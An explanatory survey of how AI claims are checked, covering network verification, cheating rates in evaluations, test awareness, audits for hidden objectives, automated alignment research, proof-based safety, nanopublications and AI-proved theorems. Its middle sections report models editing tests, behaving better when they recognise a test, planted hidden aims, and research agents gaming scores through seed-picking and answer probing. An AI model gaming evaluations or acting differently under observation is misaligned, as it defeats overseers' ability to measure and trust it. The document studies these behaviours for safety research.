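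Most verifiers work through the network layer by layer and calculate limits on the numbers each layer can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how these limits become too loose. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and the next calculates a + b. The result is always 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. The simplest method finds that a and b each lie between −2 and 2, ignores the connection between them, and gives limits of −4 and 4 for their sum. If the property requires a result below 3, this method can't confirm the property, even though it holds.

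Better methods keep track of such connections. If the limits are still too loose, a verifier can split the region into smaller pieces and check each one separately. Splitting eventually gives a definite answer, but the time it takes can grow exponentially, because the problem is NP-complete for one of the most common types of network.

An annual competition compares the available tools, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool got 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organizers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a counterexample that works. They could therefore miss a false proof if no other tool found a counterexample.

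Rounding causes another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but a real network rounds its results. Until 2026, the organizers accepted counterexamples that broke the limits very slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. They now require the input to satisfy the limits exactly, and they run every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how that software does its arithmetic.

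A network's number of weights is a poor guide to whether these tools can handle it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated limits for a network with about a billion weights but only one hidden layer. On a much smaller network with six layers, one way of dividing the work between two chips loosened the limits by more than 700 units. However, they obtained a complete proof of one property of a ResNet, a fairly deep image classifier.

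Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to certify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), proofs for transformers with up to 265,000 weights took about 54 seconds per input, and the proofs' advantage over the simplest method shrank as the networks grew. The paper also certified at least 90% of 30 test inputs for BERT-tiny, a language model with about four million weights, but only for very small changes. Its experiments extend to a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which is thousands of times smaller than the largest current models.

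*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) points out that the guarantees available for large language models may cover a filter around the model, its average behaviour on some set of prompts, or the actions it takes while running. None of them bounds the worst the network itself could do. Robustness is also far from the properties alignment researchers care about most. For example, nobody has a formula for "gives harmful advice" that a verifier could use.

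### Compact proofs

Compact proofs cover a network's accuracy on all its inputs, rather than on those close to one example. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can try them all. The team wanted to use an explanation of how the networks work to prove nearly the same result with much less computation.

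The networks give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. A proof that uses this explanation can handle similar lists as a group. For any part of the network that the explanation leaves out, the proof must use the worst case.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
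| Treat the parts of the network separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut cuts the computing by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five points. The next one lowers it by another 25 because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small effects that look like noise. If ten such effects of size 1 are independent, they typically add up to about 3, since many cancel out. Without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. In a deep network, these allowances can grow until the proved accuracy is close to zero.

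Each of these networks has only about 8,300 weights. Researchers have since found compact proofs for networks that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and similar operations on other groups. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people have done by hand. AI systems that can formalize a textbook might well speed this up, but they would still need explanations good enough to keep the errors from building up.

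### What one example can settle

To show that a model can behave in some way, a researcher needs only one example that others can rerun. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. If a model was supposed to fix a program but edited the tests instead, a script can detect this by comparing the test files before and after. It is harder to check automatically whether a model lied, because someone has to judge what the model had reason to believe.

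Rare behaviour may take many attempts to reproduce. If a model cheats once in 1,000 runs, another researcher will need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The original researcher should therefore publish the number of attempts as well as the best example. Readers also need the model's full instructions, since a model that cheats after someone tells it to win at any cost is less surprising than one that cheats unprompted.

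### How much a measured rate proves

Suppose a company tests an AI agent in 25 scenarios that each offer an opportunity to cheat, and runs each scenario 20 times. The agent cheats in four of the 500 runs, a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2%. This interval applies only to further runs of the same scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would cheat in 4% of runs. Even if a model never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from a large collection, it might still cheat in up to 11% of the collection.

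The grading matters most for the lowest scores. If an AI judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs as cheating, a model that never cheated would still score about 1%.

For the most serious failures, developers hope to see none at all. If a model fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

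```
p ≈ 3/n
```

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. At $1 a run, that would cost $3 million, and a single failure would raise the required number of runs to about 4.7 million. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would average 100 failures a day.

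Such numbers can easily be too optimistic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a self-driving car with a million safe miles probably fails less than once per million miles, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is three failures per million miles. The paper also notes that its estimate holds only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

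The test inputs must also resemble the ones the model will receive in use. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, three million runs without that phrase will not reveal the problem. Researchers can often find a failure much faster by searching for inputs that cause one than by sampling at random, but an unsuccessful search does not give a bound on the failure rate.

### When a model knows it is being tested

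A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Let r be the share of test runs that it recognises and b the rate at which it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, the measured rate is:

```
(1 − r) × b
```

If the model recognises 90% of tests (r) and misbehaves in 10% of real use (b), testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 1%. If they see no misbehaviour in 300 runs, only about 30 of those runs show what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the upper bound on the real-use rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, clean runs put no bound on that rate.

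Researchers can estimate r by counting the runs in which a model mentions that it might be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A better approach is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. For this reason, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic in version 2.0 of Petri, its auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and acts them out with the model under test. Nobody can confirm that r has reached zero, so low rates of misbehaviour are weaker evidence than high ones. A model that cheats in most of its test runs has a problem whether or not it recognises them as tests.

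### Claims about what happens inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network produces its answers, and they can test an explanation by changing the network. Gross and colleagues' explanation implied that the order of the four input numbers should hardly matter. In a test that anyone with the weights can repeat, they removed the effect of order on the networks' attention, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

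The same kind of test is less conclusive when the explanation uses a concept such as deception. Suppose researchers suppress a pattern of activity that they believe represents deception, and the model's score on a deception test improves. A computer can confirm the improvement, but suppressing the pattern may simply have made the model more cautious, so that it refuses questions it used to answer with lies.

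Most of these experiments also use a sample of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses network verification to extend a finding from one input to all nearby inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound with less computation. Both methods currently work best on networks much smaller than those people most want to explain.

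Another way to test an interpretability method is to plant a trait in a model and see whether people using the method can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known mistakes in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the hidden aim. The fourth had no access to the weights or training data. Anthropic has since reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, an easier case than a model that hides its intentions.

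Researchers can measure how often an auditing method is wrong by testing it on models with planted traits. Suppose auditors must say whether each of 40 models has a hidden aim, and 20 of them do. If the auditors correctly flag 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag two of the others, a script can calculate that the detection rate, q, is 90% and the false-positive rate, f, is 10%. With so few models, the true q could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

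If 1% of real models had hidden aims and the audit worked equally well on them, a clean result would reduce the chance of a hidden aim from 1% to about 0.1%. But an aim that emerges during ordinary training may be harder to find than one researchers deliberately added, and they can't measure how much harder without a collection of natural examples.

Nobody can check directly that a model has no hidden aim, because the claim covers everything the model might ever do and "aim" has no agreed definition in terms of its weights. A developer can instead report that an audit with a measured success rate found no hidden aim, which is useful evidence for a narrower claim.

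### AI systems that do alignment research for a score

A claim that a training method will work on stronger models can at least be tested once those models exist, when researchers can compare the method's performance with their predictions. In 2026, Anthropic ran several experiments in which AI agents developed alignment methods to raise an automatic score, and each time tested whether the gains carried over to other data or models.

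The first of these began with weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

```
(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)
```

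The teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong model it trains, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat data and recovered at most 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

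The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Because submissions were unlimited, an agent could also work out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours. On maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but repeated use of the same test data may still have raised the 0.97 somewhat.

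The results on other data are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding result was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, produced a gain of only 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. The announcement describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues' technical report identifies the method used as one that had recovered 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that reached 0.97 would have worked on Sonnet 4.

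Other agents worked directly on bad behaviour. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced problems such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), followed in August. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

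For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. Using the geometric mean discourages methods that improve only some of the benchmarks. When the agents worked on just one benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

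For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted in Petri's simulated conversations. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. The most common form was rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 was a method the team reported as its best.

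The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts.

The methods may have harmed the model's general abilities more than the summary suggests. Each method had to pass a check that it did not make the model significantly worse on three general tests. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check rules out a collapse in ability, but the claim that the methods largely preserve ability is weaker than it sounds.

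Chen and colleagues also tried using a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic presents this as an early positive sign. But Sonnet 5 had more than 50 attempts at raising the same Petri score, so the 65% was not measured on a fresh test. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a far more capable model.

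### The dispute over proof-based safety

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous AI systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also hide a trigger in a model that would be cryptographically hard to find. The authors want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee based on three things:

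- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
- A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model could be a set of equations for how insulin changes blood sugar, with a range for each uncertain number. The specification could require blood sugar to stay above 4 millimoles per litre. A proof would cover every situation in the world model, including ones no tester had thought of, and would hold even if the system could recognise a test.

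The verifier could check each plan or program that a huge network produced instead of analysing the network itself, as a kernel checks a proof without examining the AI system that wrote it. The physicist Max Tegmark describes another possibility in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team extracted the method that a small network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as an ordinary program, and proved the program correct for all numbers.

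Critics object that no machine can check whether the world model matches the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

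The same essay argues that biology is far too complicated to model in the detail that a guarantee would need. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool, objects more generally that someone who proves a system is safe in a world model still has to persuade others that the model is accurate.

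Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but someone has to estimate ε from experience, so the guarantee again depends partly on testing.

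They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system could succeed by predicting only the consequences of its chosen plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit.

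A stronger reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. A reader of the insulin proof can ask a doctor whether the equations are right for children, whereas a long list of good test results doesn't show which assumptions to question.

Whether a machine can check a guarantee also depends on how broad the guarantee is. According to a comment published with the *Limitations* essay, the essay attacks much broader claims than researchers have made. Proving that no DNA sequence could ever harm anyone would require an impossible simulation, but proving that a DNA synthesizer will refuse to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens is an ordinary software problem. The narrower proof provides no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

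The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its Safeguarded AI programme towards such narrower problems. The programme originally aimed to show that AI systems could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme had also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that specialised ones no longer seemed worth the money.

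The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and one proposed demonstration is a verified firewall for systems such as power grids. Engineers know exactly how a firewall's software should handle each message, so the world model and specification can be much smaller than for a chatbot. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people audit them. An auditor of the firewall, for example, would have to notice if the model left out the possibility of an employee giving an attacker a password.

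## Writing claims in a form machines can compare

Two papers can report different scores for the same method on the same test without anyone noticing, because the numbers are in tables in separate PDFs. A computer can compare the scores only if both are in the same format, with the same names for the method and the test.

Biologists ran into this problem early because thousands of their papers report links between genes, drugs and diseases. Mons and Velterop, in *Nano-Publication in the e-science era*, complained that the life sciences produced data much faster than anyone could handle, so much of it went unnoticed. Groth, Gibson and Velterop (2010), in *The anatomy of a nanopublication*, proposed a format for publishing each core scientific statement with its context, so that computers could find and connect the statements.

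### The parts of a nanopublication

A nanopublication has three main parts. The assertion is the claim, broken into statements that each connect a subject to an object through a relation, such as "aspirin – treats – headache". The provenance records where the assertion came from, such as a paper or dataset. The publication information records who published the nanopublication, when, and under what licence.

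Suppose a paper about an imaginary language model contains this sentence: "Heron answers about 72% of QuizBench questions correctly, which suggests that small models may benefit from longer training." One of its authors, Ana Silva, could publish the score as follows. Short names stand in for the web addresses that a real nanopublication uses:

```
head {
  thisNanopub  a                   Nanopublication ;
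               hasAssertion        assertion ;
               hasProvenance       provenance ;
               hasPublicationInfo  publicationInfo .
}
assertion {
  result       a                   BenchmarkResult ;
               model               Heron-7B-v1.0 ;
               benchmark           QuizBench-v2.1 ;
               split               test ;
               metric              accuracy ;
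               value               0.72 ;
               examplesInPrompt    5 ;
               runs                3 .
}
provenance {
  assertion    wasDerivedFrom      HeronPaper ;
               wasAttributedTo     AnaSilva .
}
publicationInfo {
  thisNanopub  created             "2026-11-20" ;
               creator             AnaSilva ;
               license             CC-BY-4.0 ;
               publicKey           "MIGf..." ;
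               signature           "Vk3p..." .
}
```

A semicolon means that the next line is about the same subject, so the assertion contains eight statements about one result. Software uses the head to identify each part.

The original sentence doesn't give the benchmark's version, the number of examples in the prompt or the number of runs. Silva had to find these elsewhere in the paper, and they make the assertion more precise than the sentence. But the assertion leaves out the word "about" and the whole second half of the sentence. Silva could publish that half as another assertion, but `longerTraining improves smallModels` is a much stronger claim than the original wording, which includes "suggests" and "may".

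Software then calculates a code from the content and makes it part of the nanopublication's identifier. If someone changes 0.72 to 0.73, the code no longer matches the content. The current network also requires a digital signature, according to *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026). To correct a mistake, Silva would publish a new version that points to the old one. A retraction works the same way, and the servers keep the old nanopublication but mark it as invalid.

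Real nanopublications may contain less than this one. In August 2024, the computer scientist Piotr Sowiński published one about how fast five database systems load data on small, cheap computers. The record on Nanopub Registry, the network's storage service, gives the version of the benchmark task and lists five measures, such as loading time, but not the measured values, which are in a separate linked dataset. A computer could use such records to find everyone who had tested the same task, but would have to open each dataset to compare the results.

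### Who publishes them

The Nanopub Registry server at the University of Vienna listed 87,631 nanopublications on August 19, 2026. An older archive holds about 11 million more, most of them unsigned, according to *How many nanopublications have been published?* (Nanopub Registry, 2026). *Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Banda and colleagues, 2018) described more than 10 million of the older ones, mostly from life science datasets about diseases, genes, proteins and drugs. People have also used the format for language collections and historical periods.

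Authors don't have to write the code by hand. Sowiński's benchmark suite, RiverBench, has a web form for researchers, and its *Reporting results* explains that each field becomes a statement in the nanopublication. Few people publish nanopublications regularly. In May 2026, one bot had signed about 41% of those linked to recognised accounts, and the ten most active publishers had signed about 87%. Everyone else had published fewer than 10,000. Many of the records also aren't research findings. Nanodash's *Nanopublications*, a list of recent additions, includes database queries and a description of software for tracking fish.

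### Related schemes

The Open Research Knowledge Graph stores structured descriptions of papers. People design a template for a research question, and others fill it in for each relevant paper, which makes the papers easy to compare. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza started from a template about early signs of drought stress in plants, with fields for sensors, growing conditions and measurements. That template was too specialised for other subjects, so they replaced it with a simpler one that covers any study of how two variables are related. A general template lets a computer compare more papers but records less about each.

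Another approach is to publish a paper's main claim in formal logic. In a 2023 field study, Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues had researchers do this for previously published claims, in what they called "formalization papers". Both the papers and their reviews were nanopublications, which are small, machine-readable publications.

A claim graph also records which claims depend on which others. *Claim Graphs for eLife Neuroscience Papers* (Mainen, 2026) divides ten eLife papers into 173 claims. One of these papers is often cited for linking two types of brain cell to two brain rhythms. In the graph, this claim depends on several simulation results, but the simulation does not model the cell types, so the link between cell types and rhythms is the paper's interpretation.

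### How accurately language models extract claims

Language models copy numbers very well. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026), a small open model extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers about machine learning on networks such as molecules. When six models read the same ten papers, their values differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons, excluding one dataset with inconsistent units. The full extraction takes about three days on two A100 chips, which costs about one cent per result at $2 per chip-hour.

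On ten manually annotated papers, 99.2% of the results the system extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of the results it should have. It was designed to reject doubtful cases. It also started with the usual task, metric and data split for each dataset, an advantage most extraction systems lack.

Complete records are harder to extract than single numbers. In *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) asked models to extract every result from 43 machine learning papers. Each record had six fields: the task, training data, test data, metric, score and type of experiment. The best model had an F1 of 93% for the scores alone but 49% for complete records, even with a list of allowed names. Without the list, the best result for complete records was 30%. Every field has to be right, so a model that got each of six fields right 90% of the time, independently, would get only 53% of records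 fully correct. Some errors were small naming differences, such as "CoNLL-2003 English" and "CoNLL-2003 English (test)".

Tan and D'Souza found worse results on 52 papers from five other fields. They asked GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL for pairs of variables with the statistical method, conditions and effect size, and reported an F1 of 0.00 for both models. That figure is doubtful, because their error analysis gives an average recall between 0.32 and 0.45 for the same task. In tasks that involved pairs of variables, 15.5% of the wrong answers reversed cause and effect, and others attached a real pair to the wrong analysis. Records with these errors can look entirely plausible.

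In prose, it is also unclear what counts as a claim. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) tested large language models on deciding whether a sentence contained a claim, and the best F1 was 0.864. A smaller model trained on labels from the large ones scored 0.877. The large models tended to find more claims per sentence than people did, and people agreed only moderately about how to structure the claims.

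The largest project, OpenEval, extracted 1.96 million claims from 16,087 eLife papers, according to Good Science Project's *We can create the future of science right now*. That is about 122 claims per paper, whereas Mainen found about 17 per paper in the same journal, so a computer could not simply match one set against the other. OpenEval's AI evaluations agreed with human reviewers 81% of the time, but this measures agreement about the claims, not the accuracy of the extraction. The Transmitter's *The next unit of science* reports that the AI assessed 93% of the claims in a paper, compared with 68% for the human reviewers.

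### What a computer can find by comparing claims

Once claims share a format, a database query can find several kinds of problem:

- Duplicates: two records give the same score for Heron on the same benchmark version. If both come from Silva's paper, they are one measurement, not independent confirmation.
- Contradictions: another record gives Heron 65% with the same version and settings.
- Missing conditions: a record leaves out the number of examples in the prompt, so nobody can tell whether it contradicts Silva's.
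- Retracted sources: a claim depends on a paper that its authors have withdrawn. When OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers in October, for example, two of them depended on an error in the other.

The last query works only if someone has recorded the dependence. It flags claims for a second look but doesn't refute them, because a claim may have other support.

Ritzert's leaderboard shows how such comparisons can reveal baselines with unduly low scores. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly better score in an earlier paper. In 38.5% of cases, using the earlier score closed at least half of the gap between the method's reported score and the best score for any method. For example, if a paper reports 70% for a method that had already scored 78%, and the best score is 85%, using the earlier score closes 8 of the 15 points.

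The 67.1% probably overstates the problem. The analysis compares each result with the best earlier score, which is partly due to luck, and doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. Even if each result were compared with just one equally good result, a paper with 20 results would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Two papers may also use the same name for different versions of a method. The share of individual results with a better earlier score, 16.8%, is less sensitive to the number of comparisons per paper but still high.

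Disagreements between papers are harder to find when the claims are in prose, because a model has to judge what one paper says about another. In *Reading Between the Citations* (2026), a model's labels of attitudes as positive, negative or neutral matched one person's labels in 83% of 150 passages.

These comparisons cannot establish that an assertion is true. If Silva had invented the 72%, the nanopublication would still have a valid identifier and signature. To check the score, someone would have to run Heron on the benchmark. A contradiction shows only that at least one record is wrong or incomplete. In one of Mainen's papers, the text gives a p-value of 0.012, but an earlier attempt to reproduce the result got 0.029, with the two sample sizes swapped. The claim graph records the difference but does not show which value is right.

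### Objections from authors and readers

Authors do the work of structuring a claim, but most of the benefit goes to people who later search the database. RiverBench gives authors automatic citations in return. An article in The Transmitter suggests reducing the work instead, by having a language model draft a structured summary of each paper for the authors to correct. This seems practical, since authors can spot a reversed cause and effect in their own results more easily than anyone else. But authors in a hurry may approve the draft without reading it.

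Different groups also use different vocabularies. Knowledge Pixels (2026), a company that develops nanopublication software, describes projects that publish shared vocabularies as they work. Language models can match different names, as Ritzert's system does when it treats "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as the same method. Grouping them this way is convenient for a leaderboard, but it would hide the effect of tuning from anyone studying it.

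Losing hedges is more serious because it can change what a paper claims. Some systems also discard other information by design. *Drift Inspector* (2026), which extracted 16,576 claims from the titles and abstracts of language-processing papers, tells its model to leave out raw numbers, so it would omit Heron's 72%.

A format can keep some of the caution in a separate field. Mainen labels the support for each claim as weak, moderate or strong. Mainen lowered one label from strong to moderate because the authors had submitted their preregistered plan after preparing the manuscript. Preregistration normally guards against choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Three labels can't capture everything that "suggests" and "may" convey, so a record should also link to the original sentence. *SUDO* (2026), a proposal for representing scholarly debate, links each claim to the exact characters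 in the paper that support it.

### Whether cheap extraction adds to the flood

Extracting a result from a benchmark table costs a cent, which largely removes the old obstacle of persuading thousands of authors to fill in forms. Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter, who built OpenEval, still argue in *Science should be machine-readable* that researchers should publish data and results in machine-readable form. That would avoid extraction errors, which matter most when software searches for something rare. Suppose software compares 10,000 pairs of results and 1% really conflict. If 0.8% of records contain an error, as in Ritzert's small test, about 1.6% of pairs will include one. The software would flag about 100 real conflicts and 160 false ones. A person can quickly dismiss a false one by looking at the two original tables, if the records link to them.

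Extracted records mostly repeat claims already in papers, so they give experts little extra to check if people use them as an index. They do harm if readers mistake a tidy database entry for a verified fact. A database should therefore show whether a model extracted the record, an author approved it or someone tested the claim.

Claims that AI systems publish themselves are different because each one is new. *Symposium* (2026) provides a format and software for communities of AI scientist agents to publish claims with their evidence. The nanopublication network uses a trust score to limit how much each account can publish. A few initial members share a total score of 1. Each keeps a tenth of their share and divides the rest among the people they endorse, so an account with 0.06 that endorses three others keeps 0.006 and passes 0.018 to each. Someone can't raise the combined score of their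 accounts by creating 1,000 fake ones. But every account above a very low threshold gets a minimum publishing allowance, so together the fake accounts could still publish a great deal.

Far more claims have already been extracted than tested. Of Mainen's 173 claims, only about 28 had been verified, some just by reading the code. For about 125 others, he could see how to check the claim but had not yet tried.

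## Judging whether a correct result matters

A proof assistant's kernel accepts trivial theorems as well as deep ones. This mattered little when proving a new theorem could take a person months, because a correct proof was then a rough sign that somebody thought the question worth the effort. When a computer can prove a theorem for ten dollars, readers need another way to decide which correct results deserve their time.

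### Answers to 147 little-known questions

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists sequences, such as the primes, with facts and conjectures about each. A Google DeepMind team collected 2,649 open conjectures from it and had Gemini choose 500 that were interesting but not famous. A Gemini-based agent translated these into Lean, and the team dropped eight for technical reasons. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the remaining 492 to general-purpose language models to prove or disprove. Each attempt could cost up to $50.

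| System | Conjectures resolved | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| Google DeepMind's earlier specialised system | 44 (9%) | About $10 |

These averages exclude the cost of failed attempts. If each of Opus 4.8's 345 failed attempts used its full $50 budget, the cost was about $127 per resolved conjecture, which is still very little for a new theorem.

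The value of the theorems is harder to judge. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and one prolific contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of all the conjectures. Neither figure shows that a conjecture is unimportant, but Adamczewski thinks most had received little attention. The models may have solved many of them because nobody had seriously tried.

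The benchmark also gave no credit for some results that mathematicians would value. For example, a model's proof that a conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture would have explained why nobody could settle the first conjecture, and mathematicians would often treat such a result as the final answer for now.

In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski (2026) offered the proofs to the encyclopedia's mailing list in August "for whatever use, if any, the community finds for them". One contributor had already begun recording results on the entries, so people who look up those sequences will see that the question is settled. The replies over the next day were mostly about mistakes in the formal statements. One "disproof" was wrong because an AI agent had confused two sequences. In another case, the model had used n = 0 to refute a conjecture that a certain term exists for every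 positive n. The first cost less than $1 and the second about $1, and Adamczewski advised people to be sceptical of anything settled for less than $5. Nobody in the discussion said what they would do with a correct result, but this is weak evidence because only a few people took part.

### A theorem that people were waiting for

The Unique Games Conjecture, by contrast, implies that for many optimization problems, it is hard to compute approximate answers even slightly better than those from a standard method. One such problem is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known algorithm always gets at least about 87.9% of the maximum number of links. If the conjecture is true, any efficient algorithm that guaranteed more could be used to efficiently solve every problem in NP, which almost no expert thinks is possible.

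Researchers had spent years proving theorems that hold if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture, released in October, removed that condition from all of them, so the result was important before anyone understood the proof. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, told him that reading the proof felt like reading "something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

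Someone who designs algorithms for splitting networks can use this theorem without reading the proof, because it gives them a reason to stop looking for a better guarantee. A theorist who wants to know why the problem is hard, or to use the same technique elsewhere, has to wait until somebody can explain the proof.

### The argument that a proof needs readers

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published an influential argument against using formal methods to prove computer programs correct. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) restate that argument and apply it to the October release. They argue that a theorem earns belief after mathematicians have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their own work. How much mathematics this process can filter depends on how much attention mathematicians can spare. A company that posts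 hundreds of unreadable proofs uses up that attention, which is why DeMillo and Lipton call the release industrial pollution.

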